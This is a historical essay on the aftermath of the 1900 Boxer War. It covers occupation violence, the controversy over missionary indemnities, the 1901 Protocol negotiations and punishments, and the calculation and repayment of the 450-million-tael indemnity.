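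Nobody counted the Chinese dead, so the available figures are rough. General Chaffee had the impression that foreign troops had killed fifty harmless labourers, including women and children, for every real Boxer. Robert Bickers, in his introduction to Bickers and Tiedemann, puts Chinese deaths in the war, military and civilian, in the tens of thousands, but this estimate combines the victims of the occupation with those of the summer's fighting. Yuan Shikai's troops also killed suspected Boxers, and some books say they killed tens of thousands in Shandong and Zhili.

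The expeditions also created bandits by driving people from their homes. By December, bands were carrying the flags of foreign armies from village to village and demanding tribute. Deserters did the same. A French patrol caught two American privates forcing some Chinese to help them rob a village near Tianjin, and an American court sentenced the two men to 21 years in Alcatraz.

### Missionaries and Mark Twain

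Some missionaries took compensation directly from villages without waiting for a treaty. The best-known was William Ament of the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, a Protestant society. On 20 September 1900 he rode with an American cavalry patrol to a village outside Beijing, saw what he took to be signs of Boxer activity, and apparently allowed local Christians to loot several houses. The patrol's commander, Captain Forsyth, threatened to turn back unless they returned the property.

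Other officers reached similar conclusions about these journeys. Lieutenant Guiney, who escorted the missionary E. G. Tewksbury on a supposed fact-finding tour, reported that Tewksbury collected silver and refused to account for it. Colonel Dickman wrote in the official campaign diary that missionaries wanted soldiers with them so that villagers would think they had an army at their disposal. The escorts soon ended. These records are strong evidence because the officers had come to China to protect the missionaries.

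The matter became public on 24 December 1900, when the New York Sun printed an interview with Ament by its correspondent, Wilbur Chamberlain. Ament defended the collections and said the Chinese would take advantage of a "soft hand". According to the dispatch, he had obtained 300 taels for each of 300 murdered converts, full payment for destroyed property, and fines worth thirteen times the compensation.

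Mark Twain quoted the dispatch in "To the Person Sitting in Darkness", an essay of February 1901 that compared the missionaries' conduct with the American war in the Philippines. He objected that Ament had made poor peasants pay several times over for other people's crimes, to support the preaching of the Gospel. The American Board replied that "thirteen times" was a transmission error for "one-third". Its secretary, Judson Smith, and the independent missionary Gilbert Reid argued that the money had gone to Chinese Christians who had lost everything. In "To My Missionary Critics", Twain answered that taking a smaller sum from innocent people was still theft.

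The correction weakened Twain's first essay, because the fines had been much smaller than he said, but the Board did not deny that Ament had collected money from whole communities. The converts were in real need, and village leaders were used to answering for their neighbours under Chinese law. But a village that believed it was innocent could hardly refuse a missionary who might return with cavalry. Hudson Taylor's China Inland Mission, which lost 58 adults and 21 children, refused compensation even when the powers later obtained it from the Chinese government.

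### The rules agreed at The Hague

In July 1899 a peace conference at The Hague had adopted rules for war on land. They prohibited pillaging a town, even one taken by assault, and confiscating private property. They also barred armies from declaring that they would give no quarter and from punishing a whole population for acts it was not collectively responsible for. Waldersee's expeditions, the looting of Beijing and the emperor's speech all conflicted with these rules.

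It is harder to say whether the rules legally applied. Hevia counts all eight invading states and China as parties to the land-war convention, but notes that governments were delivering their ratifications while the looting was under way. The United States did not ratify the convention until 1902, and China did not join until 1907. The convention bound its members only in wars between themselves, so a lawyer could have argued that it did not cover the war in China.

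The armies also had their own rules. An American general order of 1863 prohibited pillage. The British *Manual of Military Law* told officers to try to prevent it, but explained how to distribute the proceeds. A British officer in Beijing claimed that the unwritten laws of war allowed soldiers to loot a city they had taken by storm. The Hague conference of 1899 had rejected this older custom.

Most defenders of the armies justified their conduct as retribution. Many newspapers thought harsh punishment was deserved because the Boxers and the court had attacked diplomats, missionaries and converts. Claude MacDonald defended the prize system as orderly, fair and moderate. The lawyer John MacDonnell replied in the *Contemporary Review* that prize money made looting worse, because it gave officers a disproportionate share and so encouraged ordinary soldiers to loot more. He traced the practice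 to Britain's wars in India.

Other critics thought the troops' conduct had undermined the stated purpose of the expedition. The *North-China Herald*, the leading British newspaper in Shanghai, supported the war but asked in August what would become of the West's boasts of civilisation if its soldiers plundered private homes. Robert Hart feared that for a century Chinese converts would regard looting and vengeance as Christian virtues. Dillon asked how Europeans could speak of civilising China when they were ruining its people and corrupting their own soldiers. The criticism had small effects. Grove stopped buying at the British auctions, and the French government returned a bronze lion that its commander had sent to Paris as a trophy.

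### Russia in Manchuria

Russia fought a separate war in the north-east. Boxers and Qing troops had attacked the railway that Russia was building across Manchuria, and for nearly four weeks they cut off Harbin, the railway's headquarters. Russia sent in an army that most estimates put at 100,000 men or more, several times larger than the force that marched on Beijing.

The worst massacre of the war took place at Blagoveshchensk, a Russian town on the north bank of the Amur, the border river, before the main Russian advance. Several thousand Chinese lived and worked in the town. In mid-July 1900 Chinese guns on the opposite bank began to shell it, and the Russian authorities ordered the police to round up the Chinese residents and expel them. On 17 July police, Cossacks and armed volunteers marched a large group a few miles upstream and told them to cross the river, although there were no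 boats. They used rifles, bayonets and axes to attack those who held back, and most of the people they forced into the water drowned. The killings continued over the next few days.

Much of the detail comes from an official Russian investigation that became public in 1910. Its evidence is credible because Russian witnesses were describing the acts of their own authorities. Estimates of the dead usually range from about 3,000 to more than 5,000, but nobody kept a list. The officials responsible received light punishments.

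Russian forces also destroyed the Sixty-Four Villages, a district on the Russian side of the Amur whose inhabitants had remained Qing subjects under an 1858 treaty. Many were Manchus or Daurs, another people of the region. The Russians killed some of the inhabitants and drove the rest across the river, then burned the town of Aigun on the southern bank. News of these massacres reached European newspapers within months. The London *Review of Reviews* listed them with the looting of Beijing as proof that Europeans had abandoned civilisation.

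By October 1900 Russia held the main cities and railways of Manchuria. In November its commander made Zengqi, the Qing governor at Shenyang (Mukden), accept an agreement to disarm Chinese troops and allow a Russian resident official in the city. The court disowned the agreement, but the Russian troops stayed. Russia and Japan later fought a war that decided who would control southern Manchuria.

### Why the occupation did not spread

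The Mutual Protection of the Southeast removed the easiest pretext for occupying the Yangzi valley, but it could not have stopped a power determined to take territory. Perdue and Sebring compare the competition for China with the European conquest of Africa and attribute the Qing court's survival after 1900 to rivalry among the powers. Germany could not expand far beyond Shandong without alarming Britain, and Britain could not occupy the Yangzi valley without inviting France and Russia to take more elsewhere.

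Governments also tried to restrain one another through promises. On 3 July John Hay, the American secretary of state, had told the other powers that the United States wanted to preserve China's territorial and administrative unity. In October Britain and Germany agreed not to use the crisis to gain territory for themselves. Britain had hoped this agreement would restrain Russia in Manchuria, but Germany later said that it did not apply there. Such promises were most effective where rival powers were already inclined to block each other and none of them had a large army on the ground.

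The difficulty of occupying China was also a reason not to partition it. The foreign armies needed tens of thousands of men to hold Beijing, Tianjin and the route between them, and still could not keep order in the surrounding villages. The court in Xi'an was far beyond the reach of their railways and river transport. Hart warned in late 1900 that partition would provoke resistance for generations and that a better-armed Boxer movement might follow. He advised the powers to keep the existing dynasty, since Chinese officials across most of the country still obeyed it. This also suited governments that wanted compensation, because only a functioning Chinese state could collect the taxes to pay it.

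## The peace terms of 1901

The powers had driven the court out of Beijing, but only the court could sign a settlement and make the rest of China keep it. The powers took four months to agree on their demands and more than eight to settle the details. Prince Qing and Li Hongzhang negotiated for China in occupied Beijing and referred the important points to Cixi in Xi'an.

In *The Boxer Rebellion*, an early American study, Clements (1915) reconstructed the talks from British and American diplomatic papers. These papers record the foreigners' arguments in detail, but they describe the court's discussions mostly as Li and Qing reported them.

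### What each power wanted

John Hay set out American aims in his circular of 3 July 1900, while the legations were still under siege. The immediate aims were to rescue the Americans in Beijing, protect American lives and property elsewhere in China, guard other American interests, and stop the disorder from spreading. In the longer term, according to the text reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the United States sought to preserve China's territory and administration and to secure equal trade in all parts of the empire. The circular stated American policy and did not bind any other government. The United States also had a commercial motive, since it had no sphere of influence in China and partition would have left its merchants trading on other powers' terms.

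In their agreement of 16 October, Britain and Germany renounced territorial gains and promised to keep China's river and coastal ports open to the trade of all nations wherever they had influence. If another power used the crisis to take territory, the two powers would consult each other about protecting their own interests. The agreement suited Germany because it kept the Yangzi valley open to German trade. Limiting the promise to places where the two powers had influence also gave Germany grounds for excluding Manchuria, where it could say it had none.

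Germany wanted severe punishments, above all for the murder of Ketteler. Russia wanted the court's goodwill while its army held Manchuria, so it argued for lighter penalties and tried to keep trade out of the negotiations. Britain had the most trade with China and wanted better commercial treaties. Japan supported the common demands but worried about threatening China with an ultimatum that the powers could not enforce. France tried to find a programme that all the powers could accept. Austria-Hungary followed Germany. Italy told its partners that its interests in China were slight and that it mainly wanted to keep the powers together.

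### From the French proposals to the Joint Note

On 18 September 1900 Germany proposed that China surrender the chief culprits before any negotiations began. The United States refused, arguing that punishment would be a better deterrent if the Chinese government carried it out. The Russian foreign minister, Lamsdorff, also preferred to leave executions to the Chinese. Claude MacDonald warned London that although the ministers could easily name the guilty, Prince Duan seemed to be running the government and would be very hard to seize.

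France offered a broader basis for talks on 4 October. It proposed punishments, a ban on arms imports, indemnities, permanent legation guards, the dismantling of the Dagu forts, and foreign military posts at two or three points between Tianjin and Dagu. The other powers accepted this as a starting point, with various reservations.

In mid-October Li and Qing submitted a draft convention of their own and invited the ministers to discuss it on the 20th. Conger reported that the German minister had not arrived, the new British minister had not taken charge and the French minister was ill. The ministers then spent two months negotiating with one another rather than with China.

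The six French points grew into twelve articles during these meetings. Conger proposed dismissing officials who failed to prevent attacks on foreigners. The German minister asked for a mission of apology and a monument to Ketteler, and his Japanese colleague wanted similar amends for Sugiyama. The Italian minister proposed a new foreign office and changes to court ceremonial. Ernest Satow, MacDonald's successor, added the revision of the commercial treaties, over Russian and French objections. Most additions passed easily, since China would bear the burden and no minister had to give up anything.

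The ministers argued over whether to call their conditions "irrevocable". Britain wanted the word, while the United States and France disliked it. The governments agreed to remove it but later put it back. Conger, the American minister, signed after the others because he had misread his instructions.

The Joint Note is dated 22 December 1900. The ministers handed it to Prince Qing at the Spanish legation on Christmas Eve, while Li was ill, according to The Spectator's *At the Spanish Legation in Pekin on Christmas Eve (Monday)* (1900). The ministers had questioned for months whether the Chinese negotiators had proper credentials. When Qing produced his and asked to see theirs, only the German minister had brought any.

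In the Note, the ministers accused China of "crimes unprecedented in human history", listed their twelve conditions, and warned that the occupation of Beijing and Zhili would continue until China met them. The court accepted all twelve on 27 December, before it knew the size of the indemnity, the boundaries of the legation quarter, the places foreign troops would hold or the full list of people to be punished. The Note left these matters for the powers to decide later, so much of the bargaining came after China had agreed to the terms.

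### Bargaining over the punishments

The court had tried to pre-empt the foreign demands by punishing officials itself. On 25 September 1900 it stripped several princes of their titles, removed Prince Duan from office and sent other senior officials for trial by government boards. It left out Yuxian, the former governor of Shanxi, and Dong Fuxiang, whose troops had attacked the legations. The foreign ministers added both names and on 16 October agreed to demand death for everyone on the list.

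On 13 November the court increased the penalties. It sentenced Duan and Prince Zhuang (Chuang), another patron of the Boxers, to life imprisonment at Shenyang, and banished Yuxian to the remotest frontier. It postponed a decision on Dong because he commanded imperial troops. The ministers called the edict "inadequate and absurd" and considered suspending the talks until China agreed to executions.

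Li answered that Cixi would never consent to the death of imperial princes or of men who commanded her soldiers. The Yangzi governors, Liu Kunyi and Zhang Zhidong, recommended banishment for the princes. Their opinion carried weight abroad because they had kept the peace in the south. In Washington, Hay asked in *Mr. Hay to Mr. Conger* whether an ultimatum might wreck the negotiations if China admitted that it could not carry out the sentences. The powers changed "the death penalty" in the draft Note to "the severest punishment in proportion to their crimes", which left room for exile.

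Dong was the hardest case because he was with the court in the north-west, his own region, and trying to arrest him could have led to a mutiny around Cixi. The other ministers kept his name in their demand, although they expected to modify it later if China proved unable to punish him. Conger reported that they thought the court might need Dong's troops to punish the others named.

By February 1901 the talks had stalled, and Field Marshal Waldersee threatened to resume the war. On 15 February he ordered the armies to be ready by the end of the month, with eight days' supplies and transport suited to mountain roads. Li and Qing urged the court in Xi'an to give way, and on 21 February it issued a further edict of punishments. The threat probably hastened the edict, though the court had already ordered some of the deaths on 13 February.

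The threat was weaker than it looked, though the court had no reliable way of knowing this. Waldersee had no special instructions from Berlin, and Conger formally objected. The British government did not want to embarrass Waldersee in public, but it privately refused to let its troops join expeditions far from Beijing.

The final sentences were a compromise:

| Person | Final punishment |
|---|---|
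| Prince Duan and his brother Zailan | Death, commuted to exile and imprisonment for life in Turkestan |
| Prince Zhuang, Yingnian, Zhao Shuqiao | Ordered to kill themselves; all dead by 24 February 1901 |
| Yuxian, Qixiu, Xu Chengyu | Executed between 22 and 26 February 1901 |
| Gangyi, Xu Tong, Li Bingheng | Already dead; stripped of their honours |
| Dong Fuxiang | Dismissed, with his final punishment left open |

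The court never carried out Duan's exile as written. Clements placed him in Manchuria, but according to later accounts he lived with a Mongol prince in Alashan, west of Ningxia. Dong died a free man in Gansu. The court also had to restore the honours of the five officials it had executed in the summer of 1900 for opposing the war.

The ministers had a second list of people to be punished in the provinces. For the murders at Quzhou alone, Britain demanded two executions, the banishment of a former governor and judge of Zhejiang, and the punishment of several other officials and members of the gentry. Rockhill, who had taken over the American side of the talks, gave the original total in *Mr. Rockhill to Mr. Hay* as 10 death sentences and 86 lesser penalties. The ministers later cut the death sentences to four, which Rockhill credited to President McKinley's instructions to prevent further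 bloodshed. The Americans were not alone in wanting lighter punishments, as Russia had refused to join the demand at all.

These bargains saved some lives. The Chinese government still pronounced the sentences, but foreign diplomats decided which officials it had to sentence and whether the penalties were heavy enough.

### What the articles removed

Article II, on punishments, and Article VI, on the indemnity, caused the longest disputes. Most of the other articles also took some decision away from the Chinese government, as the text in UCLA's *Boxer Protocol (Peking)* (1901) shows.

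| Article | What China had to accept | Decision it lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, III, IV | Missions of apology to Germany and Japan; monuments to Ketteler and in desecrated foreign cemeteries | How to make amends for the attacks | Single acts, mostly in 1901 |
| II (part) | No official examinations in cities where foreigners had been killed or cruelly treated | Where to select its officials | Five years |
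| V | No imports of arms, ammunition or materials used only to make them | How to equip its army from abroad | Two years, renewable if the powers saw a need |
| VII | A legation quarter under foreign control, with permanent guards | Who could live, govern and bear arms in part of the capital | No end date |
| VIII | Demolition of the Dagu forts and others on the way to Beijing | How to defend the capital from the sea | No end date |
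| IX | Foreign troops at twelve places between Beijing and the coast | Which armies could be stationed in Zhili | No end date |
| X | Death for members of anti-foreign societies; dismissal of officials who failed to stop attacks | Penalties under its own law and control of appointments | No end date; edicts on display for two years |
| XI | New commercial negotiations; boards to improve two rivers | When to reopen its treaties; sole control of the river works | Shanghai river costs set for 20 years |
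| XII | A new foreign ministry and new rules for receiving envoys | The rank of a ministry and the ceremonial of its own court | No end date |

The apologies humiliated the government but did little lasting damage to its power. China built an arch across the street where Ketteler had died, inscribed with the emperor's regrets in Latin, German and Chinese. The emperor's half-brother, Prince Chun, travelled to Berlin to apologise. On the way, he stopped in Switzerland when he learned that Wilhelm II expected the prince's attendants to kowtow, and Germany dropped the demand. Natong, a senior finance official, took the court's regrets to Japan.

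The ban on examinations targeted the gentry. Passing them was the main route to office, so educated families in the affected cities had a personal reason to restrain their neighbours. The ban also penalised candidates who had done nothing wrong. It ended early because the court abolished the examination system in 1905.

Japan had doubts about the arms ban from the start. Its foreign minister, Aoki, argued that China needed weapons to keep order and could make them in the interior in any case. Other governments also thought a permanent ban impossible, which is why the ban had a two-year limit. The Protocol did not stop China from manufacturing weapons, so its arsenals could keep making them from materials that also had other uses.

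Three articles of the Protocol changed the defence of the capital. France had asked for a few posts between Tianjin and Dagu. The ministers then noted that ice closed Dagu to shipping from December to February, so troops would have to land in winter at Qinhuangdao or Shanhaiguan, further north-east. The twelve places in the Protocol therefore stretched from just outside Beijing to Shanhaiguan, about 260 miles by way of Dagu. The United States had wanted to disarm the Dagu forts without destroying them, but the other powers insisted on demolition.

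France had proposed only guards for the legations, but the ministers added a fortified quarter where no Chinese could live. Li and Qing objected to the area it would cover, and Rockhill thought one company of infantry would be enough for the American legation. In the summer of 1901 the ministers refused to let the Chinese negotiators bring some 3,000 troops to police Beijing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Index* to the American papers.

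In June 1900 the court could order its army to stop Seymour on the way to Beijing. After the Protocol, foreign soldiers held the railway and a strongpoint inside the capital, and China had no forts at the river mouth to delay reinforcements. This loss was much more serious than the apologies or the temporary bans, and it lasted longer. Japan had troops in north China under Article IX when war broke out in 1937, and Britain and the United States did not give up their rights under the Protocol until 1943.

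Conger had proposed the rule on officials because the court often transferred men whom foreigners had forced out, and sometimes promoted them. An official who failed to suppress an attack at once and punish those responsible would now lose his post and could never hold another. The rule also covered "other infractions of the Treaties", so in principle a consul could use it in a dispute over taxes as well as after a riot. Enforcement still depended on the court, which had interpreted the sentences of Duan and Dong loosely.

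The new foreign ministry was the least damaging of the permanent changes. In July 1901 the court replaced the Zongli Yamen with the Waiwubu (Wai-wu Pu) and ranked it above the six older ministries, including those for finance, war and justice. China needed a regular department for foreign affairs, but foreign governments had chosen its form and rank. France, Japan and Russia had opposed including this reform in the Joint Note.

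### What the court kept

China ceded no territory in the Protocol. In early 1901, Russia pressed for a separate treaty that would have confirmed its privileges in Manchuria. Britain, Japan and the Yangzi governors urged the court to reject it, and the court refused to sign, but the Russian army stayed in Manchuria.

The powers took land in Tianjin despite the American promise to preserve Chinese territory. In November 1900 Russia claimed part of the river bank there by "right of conquest", and Belgium, France, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Japan and Germany marked out new or larger concessions. Conger called this a "grab game", but in February 1901 he reserved a small tract that the United States had given up years before. He wanted it for an international settlement or, failing that, an American concession. He declined Li's offer of a larger site further down the river, and in November Hay let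 the matter drop.

Cixi also stayed in power. In the preamble to the Joint Note, the ministers stated that the troops besieging the legations had obeyed orders from the palace, but their demands did not name her. The omission may help explain why she accepted the Note within three days. Removing her would have meant finding a new government and then protecting it. Like Hart, Lamsdorff wanted to keep the existing authority in place. He had warned in the autumn that further advances could leave China with a puppet government dependent on foreign troops.

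The court's weakness therefore gave it some bargaining power. Without its cooperation, the powers would have had to pursue Duan and Dong across north-west China. Li could also argue that the court was unable to meet a demand. The powers could not easily disprove this from Beijing, and it was plausible after a summer in which governors had ignored the court's orders.

Divisions among the powers also helped the court. It won its main concessions on punishments, where Germany wanted more executions than the United States, Russia or Japan would insist on. It won almost nothing on the garrisons and the legation quarter, which all the powers wanted in some form. The court may also have fought harder for the princes than for the forts. The diplomatic papers contain too little of what Cixi and her advisers said in private to show whether this mattered more than the divisions among the powers.

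Li and Qing signed the Protocol on 7 September 1901. It required foreign troops, except for the legation guards and the twelve garrisons, to leave Beijing on 17 September and the rest of Zhili on 22 September. UCLA's copy gives the date for leaving Beijing as the 7th, but Directory and Chronicle's *Final Protocol Between China and Eleven Powers, 1901* (1917) has the 17th, which is more plausible because the army was still in the city on the day of signing. Li died in November. Cixi returned to Beijing in January 1902, travelling the last part of the way by train.

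## How the indemnity was calculated

The Joint Note had left the size of the indemnity open, and the powers settled on 450 million haikwan taels in May 1901. They fixed the debt in gold and charged 4 per cent interest over 39 years. With interest, the scheduled payments came to more than 982 million taels, and a fall in the price of silver would raise the cost further.

### What the powers claimed

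In the Joint Note, the ministers demanded compensation for governments, companies and societies, private individuals, and Chinese who had suffered because they worked for foreigners. Governments claimed the cost of sending and keeping their armies in China, missions claimed for burnt churches, and firms claimed for lost property. The ministers discussed common rules for private claims, but no outside body audited what each government said its army had cost.

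Military spending accounted for most of the bill. British subjects lodged private claims of £1,606,277, which a commissioner later reduced, according to Hansard (1904). Britain's final share was about £7.6 million, so at least about 79% of it was for the government's own costs. The powers counted expenses up to 1 July 1901, so China also paid for the occupation and for the German troops who had arrived after the siege.

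The powers gave China no credit in the Protocol for what their soldiers had looted. *The Boxer Indemnity* (2006) notes that in north China the allies had taken both plunder and an indemnity, although an indemnity could count as progress over plunder. Local officials also made separate settlements with missionaries. Chang and Kao (2023), in *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925*, put the total for these settlements at 22.3 million taels, or 16.9 million after the powers moved some of them into the main indemnity.

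The early claims were rough. In April 1901, *The Claims for Indemnities* (Marlborough Express, 1901) printed semi-official figures from Berlin, excluding private losses, of £17 million for Russia, £13 million for France, £12 million for Germany and £5 million for Britain. In the same report, Rockhill put the French claim at only £8 million and the total for all the powers at £63 million. A week later the British government told Parliament that only the United States had specified its claim, which was $20 million. When a member asked whether Russia had offered to ask for less if China accepted its terms in Manchuria, the government said it had no information of such an offer (Hansard, 1901).

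### What China could pay

The ministers appointed a committee to study China's finances, and Satow and Hart both wrote memoranda on the subject. Hart estimated that the Chinese government received about 88 million taels a year and spent about 101 million. On those figures, it had no surplus to pay an indemnity and would have to find new revenue or cut spending.

Hay told Conger that the US president favoured a lump sum within China's means, which the powers would then divide among themselves. Under that plan, a government that exaggerated its costs would be taking money from the other claimants, whereas if the powers simply added up their claims, the excess would come from China. Hay also had commercial reasons for moderation, since a bankrupt China would buy little from American merchants and might fall under the financial control of its largest creditors.

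In May Rockhill proposed a total of about £40 million, or 270 million taels. The New Zealand Times' *China and the Powers* (1901) reported on the 25th that the other ministers had rejected a reduction. On the same day Rockhill told Washington that Germany, Britain and Italy had officially accepted 450 million taels and that the rest would follow. He also raised the possibility of arbitration at The Hague, though he thought it would only cause delay.

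Britain had the largest trade with China and only about a ninth of the claims, so it stood to lose more from a ruined market than most of its partners. In May 1901 The Spectator's *The representatives of the Powers at Pekin have finally agreed* reported that the ministers would demand £65 million. It expected Cixi to propose doubling import duties to 10 per cent, which would make trade and the buyers of European goods pay for the war. The magazine argued for a smaller total. The British government shared the concern about trade, but once it had accepted the 450 million taels it focused mainly on how China would pay.

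One plan was for China to borrow the whole sum at once, with the powers guaranteeing the loan. According to a July 1901 article in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the British objected that a joint guarantee would let the other powers profit from Britain's better credit. They also objected that if each power guaranteed its own part, a Chinese default would invite that power to seize Chinese assets, possibly territory. Satow proposed that China give each power bonds for the amount of its claim, two-thirds immediately and one-third five years later. The powers adopted the idea of bonds but changed the timetable. Japan at first objected to bonds at 4 per cent because it paid a higher rate on its own borrowing and would lose money on them.

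China's negotiators accepted the total before they accepted the interest. In mid-May, Hong Kong's Daily Press reported an offer of 450 million taels in about thirty instalments. Thirty payments of 15 million would have covered the principal but no interest. The court formally agreed to the 450 million on 29 May, according to the official British print of the Protocol, FCDO (1902).

### One tael for each Chinese

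The negotiations suggest that the indemnity reached 450 million taels as the powers revised and rounded their claims. The total reported in April was £63 million, or 420 million taels at three shillings each. The total reported in May was £65 million, or about 433 million taels, and the final 450 million taels were worth £67.5 million. Many popular accounts instead explain the figure as one tael for every person in China, a deliberate humiliation of the whole people.

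Nobody knew China's exact population. Contemporary estimates of about 400 million were common, but Rockhill later argued that the population was probably below 275 million. The Office of the Historian's index to the American papers has dozens of entries on the indemnity, covering claims, revenues, bonds and interest, but none on population. Somebody at the talks may have noticed that the indemnity in taels was close to the population estimates, but there is no good evidence that the powers chose the sum for that reason.

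### How the powers divided the money

By July 1901 the claims had reached about 462 million taels, so the powers had to cut them by nearly 3 per cent overall. They agreed on the final shares in June 1902.

| Recipient | Haikwan taels | Share (%) | Value at 3 shillings (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 130,371,120 | 28.97 | 19.56 |
| Germany | 90,070,515 | 20.02 | 13.51 |
| France | 70,878,240 | 15.75 | 10.63 |
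| Britain | 50,620,545 | 11.25 | 7.59 |
| Japan | 34,793,100 | 7.73 | 5.22 |
| United States | 32,939,055 | 7.32 | 4.94 |
| Italy | 26,617,005 | 5.91 | 3.99 |
| Belgium | 8,484,345 | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Austria-Hungary | 4,003,920 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Netherlands | 782,100 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Spain | 135,315 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Portugal | 92,250 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sweden and Norway | 62,820 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Various international claims | 149,670 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
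| Total | 450,000,000 | 100 | 67.5 |

The amounts in taels add up to exactly 450 million. Some popular lists give Italy 7.32 per cent, the same share as the United States, so their percentages add up to more than 100.

The American share also appears in dollars in China's bond to the United States, which Chang and Kao cite. The bond was for $24,440,778.81, exactly 32,939,055 taels at the Protocol rate of $0.742 to the tael. The final American claim was $25 million, far more than American losses and costs, and the reduction lowered it by only about 2 per cent.

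Each power's share of the indemnity had little to do with its part in rescuing the legations. Japan sent the most men in the summer of 1900 but received less than 8 per cent. Germany received 20 per cent, largely for the troops it sent after the siege. Russia's claim included the costs of its war in Manchuria and the damage to its railway there.

A cable in Papers Past's *War in China* reported that Washington had told Rockhill to press for dividing the indemnity only by the number of troops each power had used. Based on the troops landed by late summer 1900, Japan would have received almost 39 per cent and Germany less than 2. According to the cable, Britain was expected to receive the largest share, which does not match those figures. The shares would have depended heavily on the date chosen for the count.

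### Thirty-nine years at 4 per cent

The powers divided the 450 million into five series of bonds. China paid 4 per cent interest on every series from the beginning, but started repaying the principal of each at a different time.

| Series | Principal (taels) | Years of repayment | Yearly payment in those years | Total paid, with interest |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | 75,000,000 | 1902–1940 | 3,829,500 | 149,350,500 |
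| B | 60,000,000 | 1911–1940 | 3,469,800 | 125,694,000 |
| C | 150,000,000 | 1915–1940 | 9,384,000 | 321,984,000 |
| D | 50,000,000 | 1916–1940 | 3,200,500 | 108,012,500 |
| E | 115,000,000 | 1932–1940 | 15,466,350 | 277,197,150 |
| Total | 450,000,000 | | | 982,238,150 |

In 1902 China owed interest of 18 million taels on the whole debt and 829,500 taels of principal on series A, a total of 18,829,500. The charge rose as repayment of each further series began:

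| Years | Total yearly charge (taels) |
|---|---:|
| 1902–1910 | 18,829,500 |
| 1911–1914 | 19,899,300 |
| 1915 | 23,283,300 |
| 1916–1931 | 24,483,800 |
| 1932–1940 | 35,350,150 |

Chang and Kao group 1915 with the four years before it, but the payments add up to their total of 982,238,150 only if the charge for 1915 was higher than in those years. They also label the percentage of principal repaid in the first year of each series as an interest rate. The interest rate was 4 per cent on all five series.

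The ministers scheduled the indemnity payments to rise as payments on China's older loans fell. By Chang and Kao's figures, the loan payments would fall from 23.6 million taels a year in 1902–1910 to 7.5 million in 1932–1940. With the indemnity, the total would be 42.4 million a year in the first period and 42.9 million in the last. For almost four decades, the total would remain nearly half of the revenue Hart had estimated.

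Interest made up 532 million of the 982 million taels China was due to pay. On Series E, for example, China would pay 4.6 million taels of interest a year for thirty years, or 138 million, before repaying any of the 115 million principal. It would then pay another 139 million over nine years. For the whole debt, the schedule required about 169 million taels between 1902 and 1910, of which less than 9 million reduced the principal. At the end of 1931, after paying 664 million, China would still have owed about 263 million.

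The long repayment period would have been expensive even if the schedule had not postponed most of the principal. If China had repaid the 450 million taels in equal yearly payments over 39 years, it would have paid about 23 million a year and 896 million in total. Postponing the principal added 86 million to the total but made the first payments about 4 million taels a year lower than equal payments would have been. The interest rate was no higher than the lowest rate on the loans China had taken to pay Japan.

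The published total also leaves out about 9 million taels of interest for the second half of 1901. According to the text in Directory and Chronicle, interest ran from 1 July of that year, but China could spread the first six months' interest over three years if it paid 4 per cent compound interest on the delayed amount. A cable in Papers Past's *The Chinese Indemnity* reports that in January 1903 China owed 9.83 million taels for the regular half-year and 3 million more for these arrears.

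### The gold clause

The powers had agreed to convert the 450 million taels into gold currencies at the exchange rate of 1 April 1901. Rockhill gave the American Treasury's rate for that day as $0.742 to the tael, and the British rate was three shillings. In Article VI of the Protocol, the powers called the sum a "gold debt" and required China to pay in gold, or in silver at the exchange rate on the day each payment fell due.

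At three shillings to the tael, the first yearly charge of 18.83 million taels was worth about £2.82 million. At 2.6 shillings, almost exactly the average rate in 1902, China would have needed about 21.7 million taels to buy the same number of pounds, nearly 3 million more.

| Year | Average value of the haikwan tael | Cost of the yearly charge in gold (million taels) |
|---|---|---:|
| 1902 | 2s 7.2d | 21.7 |
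| 1903 | 2s 7.7d | 21.4 |
| 1904 | 2s 10.4d | 19.7 |
| 1905 | 3s 0.1d | 18.8 |
| 1906 | 3s 3.5d | 17.2 |
| 1907 | 3s 3d | 17.4 |
| 1908 | 2s 8d | 21.2 |
| 1909 | 2s 7.2d | 21.7 |
| 1910 | 2s 8.3d | 21.0 |

The exchange rates come from Chang and Kao, who took them from a Customs report. The costs are calculated as if China bought pounds for the whole charge at each year's average rate, and they exclude the arrears from 1901. On that basis, nine years of payments would have cost about 180 million taels, about 6 per cent more than scheduled. The percentage increase over the whole period was smaller than in the worst years, but the government could not know in advance which years would be bad.

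British ministers saw the problem quickly. In May 1902 Arthur Balfour, then leader of the House of Commons, said that the tael had fallen from three shillings to about 2s 3d since September (Hansard 1902). He also gave the indemnity as 400 million taels, when it was 450 million. His exchange rate looks too low, since the tael averaged 2s 7.2d that year, but he was right that silver had fallen sharply.

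### The dispute of 1902 to 1905

China paid the scheduled amounts in silver taels, which bought less gold than the powers had expected. Wellington Koo, China's acting foreign minister, recounted the dispute in a note of December 1923, enclosed in Schurman's *The Minister in China (Schurman) to the Secretary of State*. China had argued that the powers had already converted the debt into silver at the Protocol rate, so it owed only the 450 million taels with 4 per cent interest stated in the bond it had signed, even if silver fell. For nearly three years China refused to make up the difference or to sign the separate gold bonds that the powers wanted.

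Historians still disagree about whether the powers were entitled to demand gold. Stanley Wright, a historian of the Customs, thought the demand was legitimate, and Wang Shu-huai argued that the Protocol left the question unclear. Chang and Kao think that China had legal grounds to resist because the Protocol's repayment schedule listed the payments in taels. Their argument is reasonable, but the powers had the better reading of a badly drafted article, because silver payments had to follow the exchange rate on the due date. That requirement would have been unnecessary if China owed a fixed number of taels.

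The powers disagreed about how hard to press China. In January 1903 China offered to pay in gold if it could collect import duties in gold, which would have protected it from a fall in the price of silver. The United States refused, saying that it was willing to accept silver. Chang and Kao say the United States led the later demand for compensation, but its earlier position shows that it had not always wanted gold. In May Britain offered to accept silver for nine years and gold after that, leaving open whether China would eventually pay the difference. Britain asked the other powers to join the plan, according to Papers Past's *Chinese Affairs*, but they did not adopt it.

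Britain received £301,488 for 1902 and £314,157 for 1903. Its share of the regular charge and the arrears from 1901 would have been about £368,000 a year at three shillings to the tael. American receipts also fell short. A statement printed by the Office of the Historian shows them below $1 million in both 1903 and 1904 and at almost $1.5 million in 1906, after the settlement.

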